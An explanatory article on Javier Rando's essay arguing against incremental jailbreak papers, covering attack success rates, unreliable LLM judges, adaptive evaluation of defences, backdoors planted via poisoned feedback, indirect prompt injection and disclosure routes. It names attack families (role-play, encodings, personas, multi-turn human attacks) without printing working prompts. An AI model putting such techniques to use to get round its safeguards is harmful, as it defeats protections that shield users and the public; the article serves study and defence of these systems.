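# Javier Rando's essay "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

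## What the essay argues and where it came from

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* is a short essay by Javier Rando, a computer scientist who studies the security of AI systems. It circulated online from 2024 and appeared in 2025 in the Blogposts track of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or built it to refuse. Rando argues that most new academic papers on jailbreaks teach readers little, and that researchers should by default work on something else.

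### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

A large language model first learns by predicting a great deal of text, which leaves it with some knowledge that could help a person do harm. Its developer then trains it further, a step called fine-tuning, and the part that teaches it to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. This mostly leaves the knowledge in place but changes how the model responds to requests for it. Many developers also add separate filters that check the user's message or the model's answer. A "safeguard" is any measure meant to stop harmful output, including refusal training and these filters.

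For a harmless illustration, suppose a library runs a chatbot for readers of detective novels and trains it never to give away the murderer. A reader asks who did it, and the chatbot declines. The reader asks again in a roundabout way, and out comes the name. The roundabout question is a jailbreak. Underneath it lies a vulnerability, a weakness in the safeguard itself: the training attached refusal to some ways of asking and missed others. A hundred differently worded questions might all exploit that one vulnerability, and much of Rando's argument turns on the difference between finding the hundred-and-first question and finding a second weakness. (The word comes from phones. iPhone owners "jailbreak" the operating system to reach features that Apple locked.)

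Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that someone can fix them. The library's staff could red-team their own chatbot by writing 100 questions it should refuse, applying one method of attack to all of them, and counting how often the chatbot gives away an ending. If it did so for 60 questions, the attack success rate would be 60%. In research papers, the questions are requests for harmful help, and the attack success rate is the share of them for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

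Experiments produce far too many answers to read by hand, so researchers often use another language model, known as an LLM judge, to decide which ones count as harmful. The measured success rate therefore depends on the questions and the judge as well as on the attack. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) observed that jailbreak papers often report rates near 100%, and thought that substantial exaggeration was perhaps more common than not. They blamed the lack of a standard, high-quality benchmark, which left each team to make up its own test.

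### Rando and the history of the text

Rando wrote the essay as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, where he had started in 2023 under Florian Tramèr and Mrinmaya Sachan. In his *CV*, which gives his surname as Rando Ramirez, he also lists work from January 2024 as a contractor in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outsiders who help assess the risks of the company's models. He spent the summer of 2024 as an intern on a safety team at Meta, and later became a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, while finishing his doctorate.

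He had also written jailbreak papers himself. His homepage, *AI Safety and Security*, lists a 2023 workshop paper with Rusheb Shah and others on jailbreaks that use personas, and a 2024 paper from his time at Meta on images that jailbreak models that accept both images and text. With Tramèr he wrote a paper for ICLR 2024 on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. According to the SPY Lab, Tramèr's research group at ETH, they found that poisoned human feedback can plant a backdoor that works as a jailbreak for any request. Rando also helped organise two attack competitions in 2024, including one in which participants searched for such backdoors.

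This record gives his complaint some weight, but it is also a little awkward for him, because the persona paper is close to role-play, his main example of an exhausted line of work. That paper came out in 2023, though, when there was less earlier work to repeat. The Meta paper is closer to what he still recommends, since he lists models that take both images and text as a setting worth exploring.

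Rando's group came to jailbreaks from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. For about a decade, the field's standard problem was the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels it. Researchers proposed many defences, but adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested, broke most of them. Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known people in the field and a frequent co-author of Rando's, drew the parallel with language models in remarks that Willison (2024) quoted that September. He said it is easy to make a model look aligned because it refuses the plain question, but there are "a million and one ways" to ask the same thing and get an answer. He also said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial images and made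 very little progress on what looked like a simple problem. People who had watched this happen had reason to worry that jailbreak research would repeat it.

The essay has changed since it first went around. An earlier build of the web page stops after recommending other problems to work on. The version in the ICLR track adds a section of objections that Rando had collected from colleagues, with his replies:

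- Researchers are poor judges of their own impact, so reviewers should take part in the judging. Rando calls this a great point, and still thinks that an essay like his can prompt people to reflect.
- Incremental papers draw people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather see the effort go to more promising problems where possible.
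- Models may really be getting more robust. He accepts that systems hold up better in practice, and credits most of the gain to closed commercial products with many components. Worst-case robustness, which is how well a system holds against the strongest attack possible, remains unsolved in his view. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, make that case at length.

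Rando does not say whose objections these are. He thanks Tramèr, Carlini, Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Paleka and Stephen Casper for discussions and comments on drafts. All five appear as co-authors on his publication list, so they had already worked with him.

### The argument in outline

Without its examples, the essay comes down to five steps.

1. **Refusal is a security feature.** Developers have models that hold hazardous knowledge and can use it. They want models that do no harm. What they do about the gap, very often, is train the model to refuse. Rando asks the reader to think of this refusal as a protection like any other in computer security, something that has to stand up to people who want to get past it.
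2. **Jailbreaks are tools for evaluating that feature.** In security, people attack protections in order to expose their weaknesses and improve them. A jailbreak does this for refusal. Rando adds a broader use: jailbreaks also help to measure how good developers are at making a model behave the way they want.
3. **The first attacks revealed new weaknesses.** Early work showed that refusal could fail when a user merely changed the input, sometimes in very simple ways. Later papers showed that software could find attacks automatically, that some of these attacks also worked on other models, and that one language model could produce jailbreaks for another. Rando values these papers because each opened a new way to exploit models at scale.
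4. **Most later papers only raise the success rate.** The typical one, as he describes it, takes models already known to fall to some method, alters the method, and reports a gain of about 5%. Yet another fictional scenario for a role-play attack is his commonest example.
5. **So researchers should, by default, not start another.** Before beginning a project they should ask whether it is likely to uncover a vulnerability that nobody knew about.

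Few people in the field would dispute the first three steps. The fourth is a factual claim about a large literature. Rando has read many of these papers, but he supports the claim with a recognisable pattern rather than a count, so "most" is his estimate. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* is an opinion piece rather than a systematic review, although the abstract in its ICLR listing describes it as a survey of the jailbreak literature.

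Rando's one piece of evidence beyond impression is that researchers testing a model's robustness still use GCG, an automated attack from 2023, rather than its slightly improved successors. This suggests little demand for new jailbreaks as measuring tools. It is a good point, but researchers may also keep using GCG because it lets them compare their results with everyone else's, even where a stronger attack would reveal more about a safeguard's limits.

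The fifth step does not follow from the first four alone, because a paper that teaches little is a waste only if its authors could have spent the time on something better. Rando believes they could. He tells readers who want to make language models safer or more secure that jailbreaks are unlikely to lead anywhere meaningful, and he points them to an agenda by Usman Anwar and colleagues that lists hundreds of specific open challenges. Rando is its third author. He says little in the essay about whether a student who can produce a competent jailbreak paper in a few months could make headway on one of those challenges in the same time, though his reply to the colleagues who defended incremental work depends on it.

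### The comparison with ImageNet

Rando writes that jailbreaks have become a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs that was the basis of a yearly image recognition contest from 2010 to 2017. Teams built programs to name the objects in the pictures, ran them on the same test set, and were ranked by error rate, with the lowest winning.

Rando is describing the habit of chasing a score, in which researchers keep the task fixed, rank methods by a single number, and justify a new paper by improving that number slightly. He says academics now aim for marginally higher attack success rates instead of a better understanding of how models fail.

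Rando uses ImageNet only as shorthand for marginal gains, which is unfair to the contest. In 2012 a deep neural network won it by a wide margin and changed the direction of the whole field. A lower error rate was also useful in itself, because it meant a program was better at recognising pictures. Only an attacker wants a higher attack success rate for its own sake. Researchers value it for what they can learn about the safeguard, so a paper that raises the rate and explains nothing has less to show than a middling ImageNet entry did.

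Jailbreak research also lacked the common test and scoring method that made ImageNet work as a contest. If Souly and colleagues are right that teams were writing their own benchmarks and often inflating the results, a five-point improvement reported in one paper may not be real, and may not be comparable with a five-point improvement in another.

### A default with exceptions

Rando's essay is milder than its title. Its central claim is that "By default, researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks", but he exempts anyone with a very good reason. To deserve a place at a main conference, he argues, a jailbreak paper should break systems whose makers claim robustness, find new vulnerabilities instead of reworking known ones, or explore a new threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do).

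Rando's criticism is also narrower than the title implies. His advice is for people choosing a research project, mostly in universities, and for the reviewers who decide which papers conferences accept. He calls a better attack on an old weakness "not very interesting academically", but he doesn't argue that companies should stop testing such attacks. A company about to release a model has good reason to try small variations on known attacks, because its users will. Rando himself was doing paid red-teaming for OpenAI in the year the essay began to circulate.

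The essay is mostly milder than its title, but the tone comes close to the title's again near the end, where Rando writes that it is time to move on to more challenging problems. This seems to reflect what worries him most. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Javier Rando*, he describes controlling a technology that may turn out more intelligent than people as possibly one of the hardest problems of the coming decades. In the essay he expresses the same concern more modestly, writing that nobody knows how to ensure that language models behave the way their makers want. He sees jailbreaks as one symptom of that problem and would like fewer people to spend their time finding more of them.

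## A new vulnerability or a better attack on an old one

Rando's advice depends on being able to tell a new vulnerability from a better attack on an old one. Another roundabout question to the library's chatbot is only a new attack on an old vulnerability. Suppose the library then adds a filter that checks typed messages but ignores writing in photographs. A reader who notices this has found a new vulnerability, because teaching the model to recognise roundabout questions would not fix the filter.

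This suggests a rough test: two attacks exploit the same vulnerability if fixing the cause of one also stops the other. Rando doesn't put it this way, but the test fits most of his examples.

### Four borderline cases

Role-play, the example Rando uses most often, is easy to classify. A new role-play story very probably works for the same reason as the old ones, and a developer who fixed the underlying cause would stop them all.

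In the ICLR Blogposts version of the essay, Rando also tells researchers not to propose new encodings, in which the attacker writes the request in some kind of code. Whether a new encoding exposes a new vulnerability depends on how broadly one describes the weakness. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers add safety training late, to a model that already handles far more kinds of input than the training can cover. That would explain why encodings work, as well as requests in other languages and, arguably, role-play. If the weakness is described this broadly, nearly every jailbreak exploits the same vulnerability, and most of the early papers Rando admires didn't find a new one. With a narrow enough description, each encoding exploits its own vulnerability. Rando needs a description between the two, which he illustrates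 with examples but doesn't define.

When a developer patches a model against a particular attack, someone changes the attack slightly and it works again. Rando calls this whack-a-mole and thinks it contributes very little, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place. But some patches block more than the attack they were made for. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one successful example from each of six attack strategies. For one defence, they used a language model to write many imitations of each example and trained a filter for users' messages on these. Averaged over three models, the success rate of new attempts with the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants of the strategies that the filter had not seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

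By the repair test, the original attacks and their variants mostly shared a vulnerability. But a filter that matched patterns in the text also worked well against the originals, and it lost much more of its effect on the variants. So whether a small change makes an attack "new" depends partly on the repair, and a paper showing which changes defeat which kinds of repair could be worth reading.

The last case is a known trick in a new medium, such as role-play spoken aloud to a model that accepts audio. Rando's advice could count for or against this work, since he discourages work on known weaknesses but encourages work on new kinds of input. The attack extends an old finding if the model's refusal training fails on speech for the same reason that it fails on text, but it exposes a separate vulnerability if the developer's filter doesn't check audio. It may be impossible to tell which is true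 before doing the work, or even afterwards if the model is a closed commercial product.

### The example of buffer overflows

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando points to an older problem in computer security as a model. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for some data. In languages such as C, nothing automatically stops the program from writing past the end of the buffer, and the excess data overwrites neighbouring memory. Williams-King and colleagues give an example in which a program writes a 7 into the 101st place of a list that has only 100. This changes an unrelated number from 5 to 7, but an attacker who controls the excess data can do much more damage.

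In 1996 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", by a writer using the name Aleph One. It explained how to overwrite the program's record of where to continue after finishing a subtask, so that it would run code supplied by the attacker. According to Rando, academics did not respond with hundreds of papers on yet another buffer overflow. The contributions that mattered were new ways to exploit the flaw and defences against it, and he names four:

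- Return-into-libc attacks send the program to code that is already in its standard library. The attacker no longer has to supply any, so a defence that only blocks supplied code fails.
- Stack canaries are secret values stored next to the record. The program checks that the value is intact before it trusts the record.
- Address randomisation loads parts of the program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to send it.
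- Control-flow integrity makes the program check that each jump leads somewhere its original code allows.

Return-into-libc is an awkward example for Rando. It exploits the same flaw as the 1996 article, a write past the end of a buffer, so by his own distinction it is a better attack on an existing vulnerability. It was important because it showed defenders that a whole type of protection was not enough. For jailbreak papers too, it may be better to ask whether the result would change what a defender does.

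His account of the literature is only partly right, and he gives no count to support it. People kept finding individual overflows in very large numbers, but they mostly reported them to software makers and public bug databases, where nobody expects a new idea. Academics also kept publishing attacks. In 2007 Hovav Shacham described return-oriented programming, which chains together short fragments of a program's existing code. A series of variants followed, several designed to get around a defence against an earlier version. Some of those papers look rather like the ones Rando complains about, although they usually targeted a specific defence.

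This research did not solve the problem either. Williams-King and colleagues write that memory errors account for about 70% of all vulnerabilities reported each year, and that no effective defence has held up once attackers studied it further. The only long-term remedies they see are proving mathematically that the code is correct, which is very laborious, or switching to a language such as Rust that rules out these errors. They draw a similar conclusion about language models, which receive user input and developer instructions as one stretch of text. They argue that defenders should change the design, because they will lose if they try to patch each new attack. Rando would probably agree, but then buffer overflows are weak evidence that choosing better papers leads to secure systems.

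### What counts as the same weakness

A buffer overflow also has a known mechanism. A programmer can find the line that writes past the end of the buffer, add a length check, and confirm that exploits relying on that line now fail. The overflow breaks an exact rule, which is that a write must stay inside the buffer.

When a jailbreak succeeds, developers can rarely point to the part of the model that failed, and the rule against harmful output isn't precisely stated. Rando has since conceded much of this. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that "harmful" content has no formal definition and that there is no clear universal standard for which inputs count as "valid" or "novel" attacks. They give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence that the user has just typed, which produces harmful text but reveals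 nothing worth knowing.

This makes the essay's main question harder to apply than it looks. Researchers can still recognise clear cases, such as a tenth jailbreak that uses a fictional scenario. In less clear cases, an author and a reviewer can disagree about whether a vulnerability is new, and they have no agreed way to settle it.

They may even disagree about whether there was a jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 "harmful" requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The comparison presented ten requests about political activities as breaches of company policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly was, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

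The same question can have large consequences outside research. In 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 under an export control because of a reported jailbreak. Willison relayed on his blog an objection from the security specialist Kate Moussouris that the model had only been fixing faulty code, which defenders need it to do.

### Is a five-point gain real?

Rando considers a 5% gain typical. For example, a known method X might succeed on 80 of 100 requests, and an altered version X′ on 85.

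Both counts depend partly on luck, in which requests the researchers happened to choose and in how the model happened to answer. If the two sets of requests are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.054,

or about 5.4 points. The gain is smaller than that. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5.5 to +15.5 points, so X′ may be much better than X, no better, or slightly worse. If the true rates really were 80% and 85%, the researchers would need about 900 requests for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. HarmBench, a widely used collection, has 400 requests, and the one that Souly and colleagues built has 313.

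Testing both methods on the same 100 requests helps, because neither can get an easier set. But even if X′ succeeded wherever X did and on five more requests, the difference would not quite be significant, because if the two methods were equally good, all five disagreements would still favour the same one about 6% of the time.

Researchers can also make a new method look better by counting its successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 tries at each request and succeeded if any answer was harmful, while the older one got a single try. A request that draws a harmful answer only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries.

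### Errors of the judges

The worked example assumes that someone can tell which answers are harmful. In practice an LLM judge usually decides, and its mistakes affect the rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct a case in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. One system still scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the second. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. The same thing can happen when researchers compare two attacks on one model, because different attacks produce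 different kinds of text and a judge may be less accurate on some kinds. Such errors could easily produce a five-point "improvement".

Souly and colleagues measured the problem in 2024 by having people score 1,361 answers. Most of the older automatic methods overstated success, and the crudest, which searched for refusal phrases, scored answers too high by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was partly because jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, so a model might stop refusing but give a useless answer. The two judges that Souly and colleagues built came close to the human scores on average.

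Later tests on harder material were less encouraging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, and found that four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. The labels covered only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The near-chance result therefore describes how judges performed on the answers that decide whether a reported success is real, and understates their accuracy in general.

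In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight published scoring methods on the same 330 answers, which again included no explicit refusals. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%, but it overstates how well some of the methods work. Two recognised none of the successful jailbreaks and still scored 71% and 78%, because most of the answers were failed jailbreaks.

The standard for human labels also varies between papers. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer to the original question, so an output that counted as a success in the first paper could count as a failure in theirs.

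This strengthens Rando's complaint, since some of the papers he finds uninteresting may not even show the small improvement they report. The problem is less serious for someone who has found a new vulnerability. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt attacks meant to show that a failure is possible, and a few answers that people have read and checked are enough to show that.

### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

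*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to supporting Rando's claim with a count. It uses 32 attack papers to test the hypothesis that new jailbreaks largely recombine tactics from earlier ones.

The papers date from November 2022 to November 2024. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, an automated pipeline extracted 16,901 "skills" from them, each a description of a single tactic, such as giving a request an academic pretext. Many overlapped, so the team compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, called primitives. They built the dictionary from attacks that predated a cutoff of 15 August 2024, then tried to reconstruct the skills in later attacks by combining primitives. On average, five to seven primitives were enough for each unseen skill. The team also scored how well the dictionary explained the unseen skills. The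 score rose as they added more attacks, then levelled off at around 4.3 to 4.4, which they interpret as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

The cutoff makes this a fair test in one respect, because the dictionary contained nothing taken from the attacks it was used to explain. The rise in the score is also some evidence that not just any collection of tactics can explain any attack. If it could, a small dictionary should have done as well as a large one.

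Still, the method may make attacks look less original than they are. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five entries from 397, so the dictionary can describe a great deal. The pipeline also turns each attack into a general description before comparing it, which tends to remove whatever was unusual. The plateau could therefore partly reflect the limits of the scoring. Running the same procedure on persuasive writing unrelated to jailbreaks, such as sales letters, could test this. If the dictionary explained those almost as well, a high score would be weak evidence that jailbreaks aren't new.

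A more basic problem with using the result to support Rando is that Dabas and colleagues measured whether attackers reuse tactics, whereas he cares about whether they reveal new weaknesses in safeguards. Return-into-libc combined a known overflow with code that was already on the machine, and someone compiling a dictionary of hacking techniques might well have classified it as a recombination. The study makes it more believable that most jailbreak papers repeat known weaknesses, but we can't use it to identify the ones that don't.

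### What incremental work is good for

Some colleagues valued incremental papers for the people and knowledge they bring to the field. Rando replied that work on more promising problems may have a larger counterfactual impact, meaning a larger effect compared with what would have happened anyway.

Dabas and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They used their dictionary to train models on many combinations of skills, and the models became substantially better at resisting attacks they had not seen, without refusing many more harmless requests. The improvement depended on covering a wider range of skills, and adding more data was not enough. The skills came from published attack papers, many of which, if their hypothesis is right, mostly reused old tactics. So the literature that Rando wants to stop growing was useful for building a defence. But if the plateau is real, each further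 paper adds less that is useful for this, and the training method can already produce new combinations before anyone publishes them.

Peng and colleagues also found a use for individual attacks, since one example of a strategy was enough to train a much better filter. But their approach requires the developer to notice a new attack quickly. A private report would alert the developer as well as a conference paper would, and sooner. Ordinary software security already works much like this, with a separate route for reporting individual bugs.

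Incremental work is also becoming harder to justify as a way to find better attacks. *Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that AI agents produced attack algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier ones, mostly by recombining existing parts and adjusting their settings. A student may still learn a lot from doing the same by hand, so that part of the colleagues' objection stands. But this is a better reason to attempt such a project than to publish the result as research.

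## What a worthwhile attack or defence paper must show

In the ICLR Blogposts version of his essay, Rando sets three standards for a jailbreak paper and gives a reason for each. The paper should break a supposedly robust system, leave known weaknesses alone, and explore new threat models. He doesn't say whether a paper has to meet all three. Requiring all three would be very strict, because a new kind of product often comes with no claim of robustness to refute.

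### Breaking a system that is supposed to hold

Rando wants researchers to attack systems that developers have trained to resist jailbreaks, and to use requests that those developers' policies forbid. Otherwise, he argues, the findings probably won't transfer to other systems.

Suppose the library had never trained its chatbot to keep endings secret. A reader who got it to name the murderer would have shown nothing about chatbots that do have such training. A reader who used an ingenious trick to get the novel's publication date wouldn't have achieved much either, since the chatbot would have told anyone who asked. Real papers make this second mistake too. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that included a request for dating-app tips, which even a clever attack gets no credit for obtaining because a chatbot would give them anyway.

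Rando's example of a suitable target is Circuit Breakers, a defence that alters a model's internal activity to cut off harmful answers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) clearly meets the standard. Its human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported attack success rates in single digits under automated attack, so anyone relying on the published figures would have badly underestimated how vulnerable those defences were.

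One drawback of this standard is that an attack's value depends on what developers have claimed, so developers who promise nothing may escape scrutiny.

### Leaving known weaknesses alone

Rando names two known weaknesses, role-play and encodings. His example of a novel vulnerability is latent-space interventions, in which the attacker changes the model's internal activity directly. Strictly speaking, this isn't a jailbreak, since the attacker needs access to the inside of the model and may leave the input alone. It is a slightly odd example for an essay on how to write a good jailbreak paper, and it may reflect how little Rando expects from further work on the wording of prompts.

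Researchers can still study known attacks without iterating on them. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) sort most successful jailbreaks into three families: attacks that exploit gaps in what safety training covered, attacks that use psychological tricks such as personas, and attacks that people or software find by optimisation. They ask how the families differ in their effect on a model's internal workings, whether a defence against one helps against the others, and why an attack made for one model so often works on another. A paper could answer one of these questions using only old attacks, and explain something about how safeguards fail without reporting a higher success rate.

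### Exploring a new threat model

Rando includes the last standard because models, their uses and their designs keep changing, so researchers can't assume that earlier findings apply to new ones. A threat model changes when the attacker's identity, goals or means change.

Anwar and colleagues describe a case where all of this changes, called indirect prompt injection. The attacker is a third party, not the user, and puts instructions into material that the model will read while working for someone else. If the library's chatbot consults readers' reviews before recommending a novel, someone who plants an instruction in a review might affect what it tells every other reader. Training the chatbot to refuse its own users' questions about endings would do little to prevent this.

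Rando mentions two settings in particular, models that take in several media at once and agents that carry out tasks for a user. The 2024 paper he wrote at Meta is an example of a worthwhile paper in the first setting. At the time, Anwar and colleagues considered it an open question whether models trained on images and text from the start are more or less robust than language models with an image component attached later. A paper that tries an old role-play story on a newly released model would not qualify, because the threat model is the same.

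### Saying what the paper is for

The three standards leave out measurement, which is a gap because a paper could present a new attack on the right system and still fail to establish its result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation can prevent fair comparisons of attacks or defences.

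In a 2026 position paper, Rando and colleagues offer a simpler rule that may be more useful. They recognise at least two good reasons for a paper, studying real-world security and advancing scientific understanding, and they want authors to say which applies. If the purpose is security, an attack can be worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even though nobody can define "harmful" precisely. If the purpose is understanding, they recommend a narrow, formally defined problem on which researchers can measure progress.

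This would settle some cases that the essay leaves unresolved. Another role-play jailbreak contributes almost nothing to science, but if it gets dangerous help from a product that millions of people use, there is a strong security reason to report it.

### Why defences need a higher bar

An attack paper needs only a few genuine successes, but a defence paper makes a claim about attacks nobody has tried yet, which is much harder to support. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls robustness "a negative goal" because establishing it would require showing that no attack can get past the defence.

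In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando tells defence researchers to hold their work to a high standard, and refers them to the lessons that researchers compiled while studying adversarial images. The main lesson of one such compilation, the guide by Carlini and colleagues, is that researchers learn very little about a new defence from a static test, which runs a fixed list of existing attacks.

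To see why, call the fixed list L, and let A be every attack that the threat model allows. For either set, let R be the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in the set succeeds. Since L is only part of A,

R(L) ≤ R(A).

A static test measures R(L), but a claim of worst-case robustness is about R(A). If the test gives 2%, the true worst case could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. The attacks on the list were usually designed against earlier defences, so there is no particular reason to expect R(L) to be close to R(A).

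Testing many inputs at random can miss failures that an attacker who knows where to look could find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%, of turning up even one failure.

### What an adaptive evaluation requires

Carlini and colleagues ask the authors of a defence to do the following:

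1. **State the threat model.** Without one, either no experiment could contradict the authors' claim, or any experiment could.
2. **Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.** This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, but only one that is easy to replace and that an attacker can't work out by querying the system.
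3. **Try hard to break it.** Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough. The authors should ask why those attacks fail, and then change them or design new ones to suit the defence.

Later critics also have to judge a defence by what was claimed for it. If it is claimed to stop only some types of attack, an attack of another type is useful research but doesn't refute that claim. Li and colleagues' result is partly of this sort, because the human testers had freedoms that the earlier automated tests lacked. The result is still important because people who misuse chatbots have those freedoms too.

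By 2020 researchers on adversarial images had largely accepted this advice, at least nominally. The share of defences that their authors tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and, for every one, cut the classifier's accuracy well below the level originally reported.

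Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Often a defence paper had reused an "adaptive" attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One paper reported about 57% accuracy under its adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues brought the 57% down to 43.9%, removing nearly all of the apparent benefit. Another defence's evaluation looked so careful that they expected the defence to survive, but they cut the accuracy of one of its two versions from 30% to 11%. They conclude only that the tests hadn't shown the defences to work, not that the ideas behind them were worthless.

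The same pattern has occurred with language models. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences, most with success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of these defences.

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a different one. That may be less true now that AI agents can design attack algorithms, as *Claudini* reported. If agents can also tailor attacks to a particular defence, authors will have less excuse for a weak evaluation.

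### Extra difficulties with language models

A defence for an image classifier usually has to withstand only small changes to the picture, and software is good at finding the most damaging ones, but someone attacking a language model can type anything. Rando and colleagues write that the best attacks now often come from human experts, so researchers testing a defence can't run a standard program and assume it has found the worst case.

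They describe two other ways to get a misleadingly good result. A defence may include a filter that works much like the LLM judge in the experiment, so the filter blocks most of what the judge would count as harmful, and the judge overlooks most of what the filter misses. Or the defended model may refuse nearly everything, which makes it safe but useless, so authors also have to measure how much the defence reduces the model's ordinary usefulness.

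The difficulty is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, 2025) reports that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and recommends limiting claims to narrow, well-defined threat models. This is probably the most practical advice for a small research group, because a few people can properly test whether a filter stops specific attackers under specific conditions, but not whether a model is robust in general.

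Static tests are still useful as a minimum standard. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* covers a 2026 test in which FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, ran about 1,500 combined attacks on four leading commercial models and deliberately left out adaptive attacks. Two models failed, which was worth knowing. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, but that didn't establish their worst-case robustness. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which works across a wide variety of harmful requests.

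### Who should judge, and what to work on instead

Rando mostly leaves researchers to apply his standards to their own plans, and people tend to believe that their own paper is the one worth writing. Some colleagues therefore wanted reviewers to apply the standards too. Rando defended his essay as a prompt for reflection and also suggested that researchers talk to colleagues and outside reviewers while a project is still an idea.

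A conference reviewer sees the paper only after its authors have spent the months that Rando would like to save them. Reviewers also miss flaws, as all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed review at a leading conference. In all but one case, the original authors accepted that the new attacks worked, so they could recognise the problem once someone showed it to them. For defences, at least, asking a sceptical colleague to attack the system before submission seems more useful than private reflection or ordinary review.

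Rando recommends the agenda by Anwar and colleagues to researchers who decide against writing a jailbreak paper. The agenda sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions under three headings: the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their place in society. The questions range from how training changes a model internally to who should decide which values it follows.

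The agenda is meant largely for junior researchers, but each question is roughly the size of a graduate thesis, so a student with only a few months would have to choose a smaller part of one.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are also one of the 18 challenges. Anwar and colleagues, Rando among them, describe security as a perpetual cycle in which better attacks and better defences are both worth researching. Their open problems include building standard tests, getting a model to stop after it has begun a harmful answer, and separating instructions from text that the model is only supposed to read. So even the alternative that Rando recommends includes jailbreak research, though mostly of a more ambitious kind.

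### A paper or a security report

A research paper should teach its readers something general. A security report helps a developer fix a vulnerability in a particular product, and it doesn't matter whether the idea is new. According to the account Willison relayed, the jailbreak that led to the US export-control ban on Claude Fable 5 was technically trivial. It would have made a dull paper, but Anthropic and the government had obvious reasons to want to know about it.

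The difficulty is that a researcher with a dull but dangerous jailbreak may have nowhere to send it. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They described these routes in August 2026:

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement and can't see the grading criteria |
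| Anthropic | Separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No place to explain the method and no promise of action |
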